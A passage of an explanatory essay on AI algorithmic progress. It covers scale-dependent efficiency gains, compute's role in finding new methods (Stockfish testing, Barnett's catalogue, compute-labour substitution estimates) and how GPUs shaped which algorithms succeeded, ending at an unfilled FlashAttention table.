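The two columns differ for the same reason that Christiano's two chess matches do. An LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10^25 operations to match a Transformer that used 1.3 × 10^22. A Transformer would need 1/360 as much compute to match an LSTM that used 1.3 × 10^22 operations, because that LSTM is a much weaker model. The definition of f(C) fixes the old method's compute, but the paper's totals correspond to fixing the Transformer's compute, which gives the larger numbers.

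Suppose that a company invents nothing after the modern Transformer but increases its training compute fivefold every year, as the leading companies have done. Its efficiency relative to the LSTM will rise by 87 per cent a year. If its budget stayed fixed and compute grew only because price-performance rose by 49 per cent a year, its efficiency would rise by about 17 per cent a year. Hardware gains therefore do increase measured algorithmic progress, but most of the 87 per cent rise comes from larger budgets.

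The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. If compute grows as they assume, the series' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers, which they take to be a constant twofold, doesn't grow at all. Years of exponential progress relative to an old baseline therefore don't show that anyone is improving on current methods.

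Estimates of algorithmic progress can also depend on the level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports an extreme case in image recognition. The compute needed to classify 60 per cent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, but the compute needed to reach 88 per cent halved about every three weeks (0.67 months). Erdil and Besiroglu took this as a reason not to measure progress at a single threshold.

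Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the argument about slopes and concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He says he is far from an expert, and his estimate leaves out methods for handling long texts, which he thinks matter but cannot quantify.

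### How far to trust the extrapolation

The main weakness is that the paper extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, assessing the first version in February 2026, noted that the LSTM runs had used less than 10^17 operations and the Transformer runs at most 10^18, while the paper drew conclusions about 10^23. He called this "heroically extrapolating". The revised version extrapolates only to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which is still about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run.

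Small errors in slope become large over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents set 25 per cent below and above the value they measured. If the curves must match the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The constrained range is more sensible, because the unconstrained curves no longer fit the experiments. In both cases most of the gain still depended on scale, so that finding is much more secure than the 3,360-fold estimate.

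The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. In their tests, two layers did worse than one at every size, and dropout, a common training technique, also made the results worse. They concede that a more thorough search at every size might have found a steeper LSTM curve. But their passages were only 128 tokens long. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that longer passages may favour Transformers, so the test could have understated the Transformer's advantage.

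Other experiments have given mixed results on whether a network's design changes the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, who found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite a 2022 study of translation by Bansal and colleagues, who found little difference in how several designs, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, improved with more data. The speech study is the closer match because it compares the same two designs.

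The 2024 data give a very different result for the Transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated its gain at 6.6-fold for 10^22 operations and 7.2-fold for 10^25. The similarity of these estimates is weak evidence against scale dependence, because the formula allowed little of it. The formula multiplied the avoidable loss by a single factor for every Transformer and kept the same exponents. If the true gain grew with compute, the fit would tend to attribute the growth to the yearly trend.

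Better data is another possible explanation, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Anson Ho thinks both better data and scale dependence matter, but doubts that either fully accounts for the measured rates. Scale dependence alone cannot explain why models kept improving in the year before his assessment, when training compute grew little.

Progress towards a fixed target is harder for the theory to explain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. Replacing LSTMs cannot explain this fall, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and ever-larger training runs cannot explain it either, because the target stayed the same. Byrnes examines a similar case, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at a six-hundredth of the cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor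 of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, code better suited to the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. He did not measure these factors, but chose them to show that his account could fit. They illustrate how a small model can become far cheaper to train without large gains from the learning algorithm.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture-of-experts, the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues treated as scale-invariant, may depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It can therefore have far more parameters than an ordinary, or dense, model without many more operations per token.

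Sanderson and colleagues classified the mixture-of-experts design as compute-dependent. They reasoned that small models have less room for specialised experts and that routing tokens to those experts adds proportionally more overhead, but they did not test this. From published comparisons, they estimated a 7- to 11-fold gain. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing the GPU hours that DeepSeek and Meta used to train two models on different chips, so it also reflects many differences besides the use of experts.

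Gundlach and colleagues reviewed other comparisons and settled on an advantage of twofold or less. Several of these comparisons held compute equal, which makes them more reliable than a comparison between two companies. But they left open whether newer ways of increasing the number of experts depend on scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two papers that suggest the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models keeps growing with training compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The papers disagree on the size of the gain, since the larger estimate is for a hundredth of the compute. If the gain does grow with compute, Gundlach and colleagues understated how much progress depends on scale. Their series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models would then show progress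 even when measured against dense Transformers, again without any new invention.

A method's advantage can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helps small runs but eventually stops helping at larger scales. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, has driven much of the recent progress, but nobody has measured how the gain from it changes with compute. Forethought expects the gain to grow, because a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward, but considers the evidence inconclusive.

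### A growing frontier and a fixed budget

Forethought compares how much algorithmic efficiency rises from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in training runs, using the higher totals from the first version of the Gundlach paper. If compute follows its historical growth, efficiency rises 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If every training run uses 10^18 operations, efficiency rises 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

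The difference in doubling times makes the fixed budget look better than it was, because most of the 155-fold gain comes from the single switch from LSTMs to Transformers. That switch gave about a 91-fold gain at that scale, according to the revised curves. Everything else contributed roughly a twofold gain in eight years. A small laboratory that already used Transformers in 2018 would have seen very little algorithmic progress by this measure, though the measure leaves out most of the benefit of better data.

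Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean if compute stopped growing. Economists usually multiply algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T to get a model's capability. Suppose that capability is instead

$$\min(A, T) \times T,$$

so that better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the training compute. If T stops growing, researchers can go on inventing better methods, but capability can't rise above T². A hardware slowdown would then end measurable progress even if it had no effect on the supply of ideas. The real relationship is unlikely to be this rigid, since some improvements clearly help at every scale.

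The experiments support the idea that more compute increases the benefit of an invention. As training runs grew, the Transformer and the Chinchilla allocation saved a larger share of the compute, though the size of the effect at today's scale is very uncertain. Whether compute caused the inventions is a separate question. The two original Transformer models in Sanderson and colleagues' estimate took only 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train, and already beat or matched translation systems that had used at least 20 times as much. Their inventors could see the advantage with far less compute than was used in 2023, although the expectation of larger machines may have steered them towards methods of this kind. The Chinchilla correction looks more dependent on compute. Byrnes points out that Kaplan's mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it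 took a series of expensive runs.

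## Computing power as an input to the search for algorithms

Hanson originally suggested that faster computers help people discover better methods, because trying out ideas uses compute. Cheaper compute lets researchers run more trials, or larger ones that are closer to how people will eventually use the method. This speeds up algorithmic progress only if researchers have promising ideas that they can't yet afford to test.

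### Chess changes tested on donated computers

Since 2013, the developers of the open-source chess engine Stockfish have publicly tested possible improvements on volunteers' computers, using a system called Fishtest. According to its documentation, a programmer submits a change, and the volunteers' machines play the changed engine against the current one in the background. The developers adopt the change only if it passes a statistical test, which typically takes tens of thousands of games.

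Each test needs so many games because most successful changes help very little. An engine one Elo point stronger than its opponent scores 50.14 per cent instead of 50. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, includes a match of 25,892 games in which a set of endgame tables was worth 10.55 points, with a margin of error of 2.25. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to one point would take about 130,000 games. By the project's figures, a change worth about half a point has an even chance of passing the test with short games, as does a change worth about one point in the test with longer games. With a tenth of the compute, the developers would have to test a tenth as many changes or accept margins of error about three times as wide.

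Testing on Fishtest has grown greatly since its launch. Soon after the launch, its creator, Gary Linscott, wrote in the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that it had played over 400,000 games, with up to six computers running at once. By the time Stockfish 16 was released, according to the Stockfish developers, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores. By November 2026 it had played over 10.3 billion games and used more than 20,900 years of processor time, or about a minute per game.

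Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the first 12 months of Fishtest and has kept improving. In short games on equal hardware, version 14 needs about six times as much thinking time as version 17 to play equally well. In longer games it needs about 16 times as much, though this figure is extrapolated from tests of time advantages up to eightfold. The Stockfish developers call reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine". They rely on donated resources, so they have a reason to stress this, but the statistics of small improvements support their claim.

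It is harder to say how much of the progress came from the extra compute, because nobody ran a second Stockfish project without it and because Fishtest also made it easier for outside programmers to contribute. One participant in the thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* estimated the gain at about 10 Elo points a month, but thought that an earlier engine, Rybka, had probably once improved as quickly and that the rival engines Komodo and Houdini had almost kept up. The returns to testing seem to have fallen. Stockfish 17, 18 and 19 each gained at most 44 to 46 points over the previous version, despite far more computing power than in 2013. Elo may understate these gains, because top engines draw most of their games.

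In the project's data, which cover versions 7 to 15, the largest gain between successive versions came with version 12, which added a small neural network for evaluating positions. The gain was 174 to 217 points, depending on the opening positions. The developers took the idea from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and test games then helped them refine it.

### The compute behind 36 training methods

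*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who divided algorithmic progress into three sources), is the best catalogue of what it took to develop new methods for language models. It lists 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each series.

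For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. The table gives five of his examples.

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | relates all tokens in a passage at once | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
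| RMSNorm (2019) | rescales signals inside the network more simply | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | divides a model's memory needs among many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these are faster ways to do the same calculation. Their inventors did not have to train a whole model to check its quality, because the result would be mathematically identical. They did need a lot of hardware for a short time, to check that the method worked across many chips.

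Among the other innovations, the operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year. Barnett estimates that price-performance grew about 1.3-fold a year and concludes that cheaper compute cannot be the only reason for the increase. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper compute would account for 28 per cent of the growth in operations, or 43 per cent using Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 1.49-fold a year. Larger budgets, longer runs or better access to chips must account for the rest.

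Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half. So would a limit of eight H100 chips, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. The two limits rule out different methods. ZeRO, for example, used far less compute than the first allows but needed about six times as much hardware as the second allows. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He notes, however, that tight limits would matter more if the trend continues, since the median innovation that needs substantial compute would take 10^24 operations by 2028.

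This is evidence against the strongest version of Hanson's hypothesis, in which hardware determines the pace of all algorithmic progress. But the catalogue has serious gaps. The biggest is that it leaves out failures, because researchers usually report the experiments that support their method and omit the ideas they dropped. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) is unusual in reporting about 3,624 GPU-hours of training and stating that this total excludes pilot runs and failed experiments. If researchers have to test 20 bad methods to find one good one, a cap on computing power that allows the final experiments may still prevent the discovery.

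Other omissions make innovations seem to have required less computing power than they did. Barnett counts only the computing power used in the paper that introduced a method, so he misses earlier work that the method built on and later work that showed it still helped in large models. The catalogue also excludes methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept secret, and all methods used after pretraining.

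The opposite error is to treat the compute researchers used as the compute they needed. Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use less. Barnett expects that researchers with capped compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and turn to ideas that take less compute to test. The 2.53-fold growth could therefore mean that good ideas now take more compute to find, or that researchers have had more compute to use. His data cannot separate these explanations.

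Counting innovations also gives minor improvements the same weight as major ones. Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with a 352-fold gain in 2023-sized training runs, yet the experiments in the Transformer paper would have been well under the GPT-2 cap. A cap that blocked half of the innovations could therefore have blocked much less than half of the progress.

### How laboratories divide their compute

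Companies' accounts include spending on failed experiments, which published papers leave out. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The reports put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but the research figure spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion on research and development. It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million.

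The largest of these runs produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Multiplying the low ends gives a cost of $130 million and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion, so the 10 per cent share for final runs is a rough estimate. Even the high figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

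| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77 to 90 per cent of the spending went on testing new methods, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

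Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and much of MiniMax's higher share comes from an uncertain estimate for its video models.

Still, these companies evidently believe that exploration deserves several times as much compute as the final run. Published papers suggest that exploration gets a much smaller share. In the Transformer paper, for example, the two main models account for about two-thirds of the operations that Barnett counted. The comparison is loose, since a paper and a company's annual budget cover different things, but it suggests that Barnett's totals could be several times too low.

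### Researchers and compute in one formula

Knowing how much compute laboratories use for research does not tell us how much faster they would progress with more. For that, economists use a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. Here the inputs are research compute K and researchers' labour L, and the output is research effort F:

$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

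The weight γ reflects the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. A laboratory short of compute can make up for it with more researchers, who might design experiments more carefully or choose better ideas to test. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the gains from adding more of the other. At σ = 0 they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. At σ = 1 the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

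Research effort then improves algorithmic efficiency A:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi}F^{\lambda}$$

θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort duplicates other work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last, so a constant research effort produces slower and slower percentage gains. Steady exponential progress then requires research effort to grow exponentially too. In the long run,

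$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} \times \text{growth rate of } F.$$

This is why *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* links algorithmic progress to the growth of compute rather than the amount of compute. Its main model leaves out labour, but an appendix adds researchers, with σ = 1. In that version, a compute slowdown slows progress less if companies keep hiring at the old rate.

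Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give rough numbers for this version, mostly from OpenAI since late 2022. Research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. They put the elasticity of research effort to compute at about 0.67 because compute made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, and a company minimising its costs will spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if companies misjudge those contributions, the spending shares reflect only what the companies believe.

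On these figures, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If price-performance, which has been rising by 49 per cent a year, stopped improving while spending and hiring kept growing at the same rates, research compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold. Algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3-fold a year instead of threefold. Hardware gains would therefore account for a noticeable part of algorithmic progress, but less than a quarter of its growth rate on a logarithmic scale. This calculation assumes that σ is 1, which nobody has established.

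### Estimating σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They observed how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If a company minimises its costs, the formula for F implies that

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

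where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. With σ = 1, compute per employee doubles as well. With σ = 0 it does not change, because extra compute would be useless without extra people. If it more than doubles, σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased compute per employee by even more. The resulting estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, was 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which makes the two strong substitutes.

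But this treats an operation in 2024 as equivalent to an operation in 2014. If researchers can learn what works in a large model only by experimenting at close to its size, each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second specification, in which the input is the number of experiments that a company can afford near the frontier:

$$E = x\,\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{training compute}}$$

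The factor x allows for learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Adding training compute to the equation lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and frontier experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

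Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Data or method | σ, input is compute | σ, input is frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

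The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the σ of 0.89 in the first column is below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. Calculating the price of compute differently was enough to change the estimate from strong substitution to a σ of about 1.

### Why the data cannot decide

The weakest numbers are those for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. A different but constant ratio would not change the estimates of σ, but a ratio that shifted over time could make both estimates wrong. OpenAI's spending suggests that the ratio can shift. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the company's spending on research and development compute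 was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as its new flagship model used less training compute than the one before.

The fixed ratio weakens the second specification most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes. So the near-zero estimate of σ is not based on observations of companies running more or fewer experiments as the price changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for that reason.

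They also argue against the first specification. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should have made no difference, but it changed σ from 2.58 to about zero. This argument would be persuasive if they had measured research compute separately, but they calculated it from training compute. The same number therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and adding training compute could change the estimate even if the first specification were correct.

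Other problems affect both columns. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Nearly everything in the data also rose or fell steadily for a decade, and series that trend over time can correlate even when they are unrelated. Companies may have bought more compute per employee because investors gave them more money or because they had learned to use larger clusters, rather than because compute was cheaper.

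### What doubling compute would achieve

The next table applies each result to a hypothetical laboratory that starts with compute and staff in balance and spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute. Research effort starts at 1. In the last column, compute means frontier experiments, and the size of the laboratory's training runs stays the same.

| Change | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
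| Twice the compute, same staff | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.00 |
| Twice the staff, same compute | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Twice as much of both | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Half the compute, same staff | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

If compute and researchers are strong substitutes, doubling compute raises research effort by 64 per cent. If they work only in fixed proportions, doubling compute has no effect, because the staff cannot use the extra experiments. Halving compute reduces research effort in every case, but most when σ is zero. The first two columns are close because σ matters little for moderate changes when it is 1 or more. With ten times the compute and the same staff, research effort would rise 6.2-fold in the first column and 4.6-fold in the second.

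In the frontier-experiments specification, compute limits research, but growth in computing power across the board does not speed it up. Suppose cheaper chips let a company double both its research compute and the size of its training runs. Each experiment then takes twice as many operations, so the company can run only as many as before, and its research effort does not change. Likewise, a general slowdown in hardware would not reduce the number of experiments if it slowed both kinds of compute equally. A rule that restricted only experiments, like the reallocation that Larsen and Dean propose, would still slow research.

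Small differences in σ matter more when one input grows enormously. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, only slightly below 1. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers, with compute fixed, would speed up AI software progress by at most a factor of about 30. With σ above 1, there would be no ceiling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves experimental compute out of the model and acknowledges that the results therefore do not cover a shortage of it.

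### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

The choice between the two specifications depends largely on whether researchers can learn what works in a large model from small trials. There is reason to doubt that they can, because some methods show their advantage mainly at scale, and researchers would miss these methods in small trials.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic. They trained language models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, fitted scaling laws to the results and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. Other researchers had found such small models unreliable. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable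 scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need this much tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The smallest models take under an hour to train on one GPU, so even a university can afford 256 runs. Lourie and colleagues used their approach to study where to put the rescaling steps in a Transformer, which had taken the field years to settle, and arrived at the placement that large models now use.

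This supports the first specification to some extent, because researchers can use compute to gain useful knowledge without frontier-sized runs. It also shows that researchers who run too few trials might reject a good method after testing it with bad settings. But the largest test model was tiny by current standards, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the exact loss. They also expect research on training data to need different techniques.

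### Experiments that could settle it

Better company records would help, but they would not solve the main problem, which is that laboratories choose their own mix of staff and compute. A team with a promising idea may get more of both, so it is hard to tell from its success which one mattered. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. They also want to test systematically whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own.

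Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute. This is the most direct way to measure σ, but it is expensive. Using AI agents instead of human researchers would be cheaper, although the answer might differ for humans. A survey would be cheaper still. Companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. These questions match the first three rows of the table above. If managers expected almost no extra progress from doubling either input alone, but a great deal from doubling both, their answers would imply a σ near zero.

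None of these designs can easily be used at frontier scale, which matters most. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether a method works in a frontier training run takes as much compute as the run itself, and very few organisations have that much. An experiment with small compute budgets could find that researchers manage well with little compute only because the models they were improving were small.

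## Algorithms fitted to hardware, and hardware improved by algorithms

More compute lets researchers test more ideas, and the design of their chips affects which ideas do well. A method that suits existing chips runs quickly, so researchers can try it on larger problems, and more of them work on it. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

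### Neural networks before and after graphics processors

Hooker's main example is the deep neural network, which has many layers of units between its input and output. By 1989, researchers had most of the necessary methods, including back-propagation, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image. But the field took decades to accept that deep networks were promising. Hooker largely blames ordinary processors (CPUs), which work through instructions in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel to memory. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which break down into a huge number of small, independent calculations. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but the market was too small to pay for them.

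Convolutional networks running on CPUs already beat other methods at reading handwritten characters in 1998, but they struggled with large images. *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, by Scherer, Schulz and Behnke, describes training on big sets of high-resolution images as too demanding for ordinary CPUs and reports that GPUs made it about a hundred times faster.

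*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2005 paper by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, is unusually direct evidence that GPUs suited some methods better than others. They chose which learning methods to move to a graphics card by how well each fit the chip, rather than by how well it learned. They rejected support vector machines (SVMs), decision trees, nearest-neighbour search and boosting because these needed too much access to memory, and kept neural networks.

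Early GPUs gave only small gains over optimised CPU code. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia card trained 3.3 times as fast as simple CPU code, but Intel's optimised CPU library was already 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 1.5 times as fast as the library. For 200 hidden units, the CPU library was faster. Similarly, in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, rewriting convolution as one large matrix multiplication made CPU training 2.4 to 3 times as fast, and a GPU version raised the speedup only to between 3.1 and 4.1 times.

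By 2010 the advantage was much larger. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain multi-layer networks with back-propagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm". Their GPU ran it 40 times as fast as a CPU. Their best network misread 0.35 per cent of the test digits, compared with 0.39 per cent for the best published result, which came from a more complicated method. Training took 115 hours on the GPU and would have taken roughly six months on the CPU. Researchers had doubted that deep networks of this kind worked any better than shallow ones, and Cireşan and colleagues could test that belief only because the GPU made training fast enough.

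Two years later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the image-recognition contest, the victory that LeCun credited to efficient GPU code. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how the hardware shaped their network. Each of their two GPUs had only 3 GB of memory, so they split the network in half and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", but they also needed an algorithmic improvement. A simpler activation function let a smaller test network learn six times as fast, and the team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

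### Were graphics processors an outside push?

An ideal test of whether hardware drives algorithms would change the available chips for reasons unrelated to AI and track the effect on AI research. The development of GPUs comes close to this. Manufacturers developed them for computer graphics and the games market made them cheap, with almost no influence from neural-network researchers. In 2005 a high-end card cost $200 to $500.

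Methods that suited GPUs also advanced more than those that did not, as one would expect if the chips mattered. Cireşan and colleagues describe a trend towards increasingly complex SVMs before 2010, and neural networks then overtook them. Mixed-integer programming solvers, which work with matrices that are mostly zeros, gained almost nothing from GPUs for a decade. A general rise in research money or talent would not explain this difference.

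This is good evidence that hardware can cause algorithmic progress, but it comes from a single episode, and Krizhevsky and colleagues also needed over a million labelled images, which had only recently become available. The episode is also better evidence about the direction of research than about its overall speed. Researchers who moved to neural networks stopped improving other methods, and nobody knows how much those would have improved.

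GPU development soon stopped being independent of AI. Steinkraus and colleagues noted in 2005 that card makers had a strong incentive to make GPUs more general-purpose, and one of the three, Ian Buck, had already moved to Nvidia. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a language for ordinary programming on GPUs. Until then, programmers had to write their calculations as drawing operations. Once AI became a major market, its needs began to influence chip design, so later GPUs cannot be treated as a cause independent of AI.

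### Transformers and recurrent networks

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM need the result of each step before they can start the next, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in sequence, however many processors are available. A Transformer compares all pairs of tokens, a million for the same passage, but the comparisons don't depend on one another and can run in parallel. *Deep Learning for Physicists (2026)* describes this trade-off, in which doubling the length of the passage doubles the training time of a recurrent network but quadruples the number of comparisons in a Transformer. On a machine that performed one operation at a time, the Transformer would still have to make the extra comparisons but couldn't run them in parallel.

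The Transformer's inventors wanted a design that allowed more parallel training. *Attention Is All You Need (2017)* says that recurrence "precludes parallelization within training examples". Processing many examples at once helps, but memory limits how many will fit. The Transformer set a record in translation after as little as 12 hours of training on eight P100 GPUs.

Parallelism cannot explain the whole advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found a large gain by counting operations, and running operations simultaneously does not reduce their number. But the hardware may have contributed indirectly. If recurrent networks were awkward to train on GPUs, researchers had less reason to tune them, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Some of the measured gain could therefore reflect years of extra attention to the design that suited GPUs.

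It is hard to prove that hardware held back a better idea. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on CPUs, but their performance "falls off a cliff" on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. This shows that the hardware made capsule networks hard to study, but not that they would have succeeded on different hardware, which Hooker acknowledges is difficult to know.

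### A faster algorithm that does more arithmetic

FlashAttention, a method for computing attention in Transformers, shows that an algorithmic gain can depend completely on the chip. An Nvidia A100 has 40 to 80 GB of main memory and about 20 MB of on-chip memory that is roughly ten times as fast. Standard attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens and writes the whole table of scores to main memory. It reads the table back to turn each row into weights that add up to one, then writes the weights to main memory and reads them back, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

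In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) avoided storing the table of scores. Their program loads a small block of data into on-chip memory, calculates the scores for that block and adds the results to a running total. It tracks each row's largest score and running sum so it can rescale the earlier results when a new block changes either value. When training needs the scores again, the program recalculates them instead of fetching them. The output is exactly the same as with standard attention. The table shows their measurements for a version of GPT-2 on an A100.

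| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
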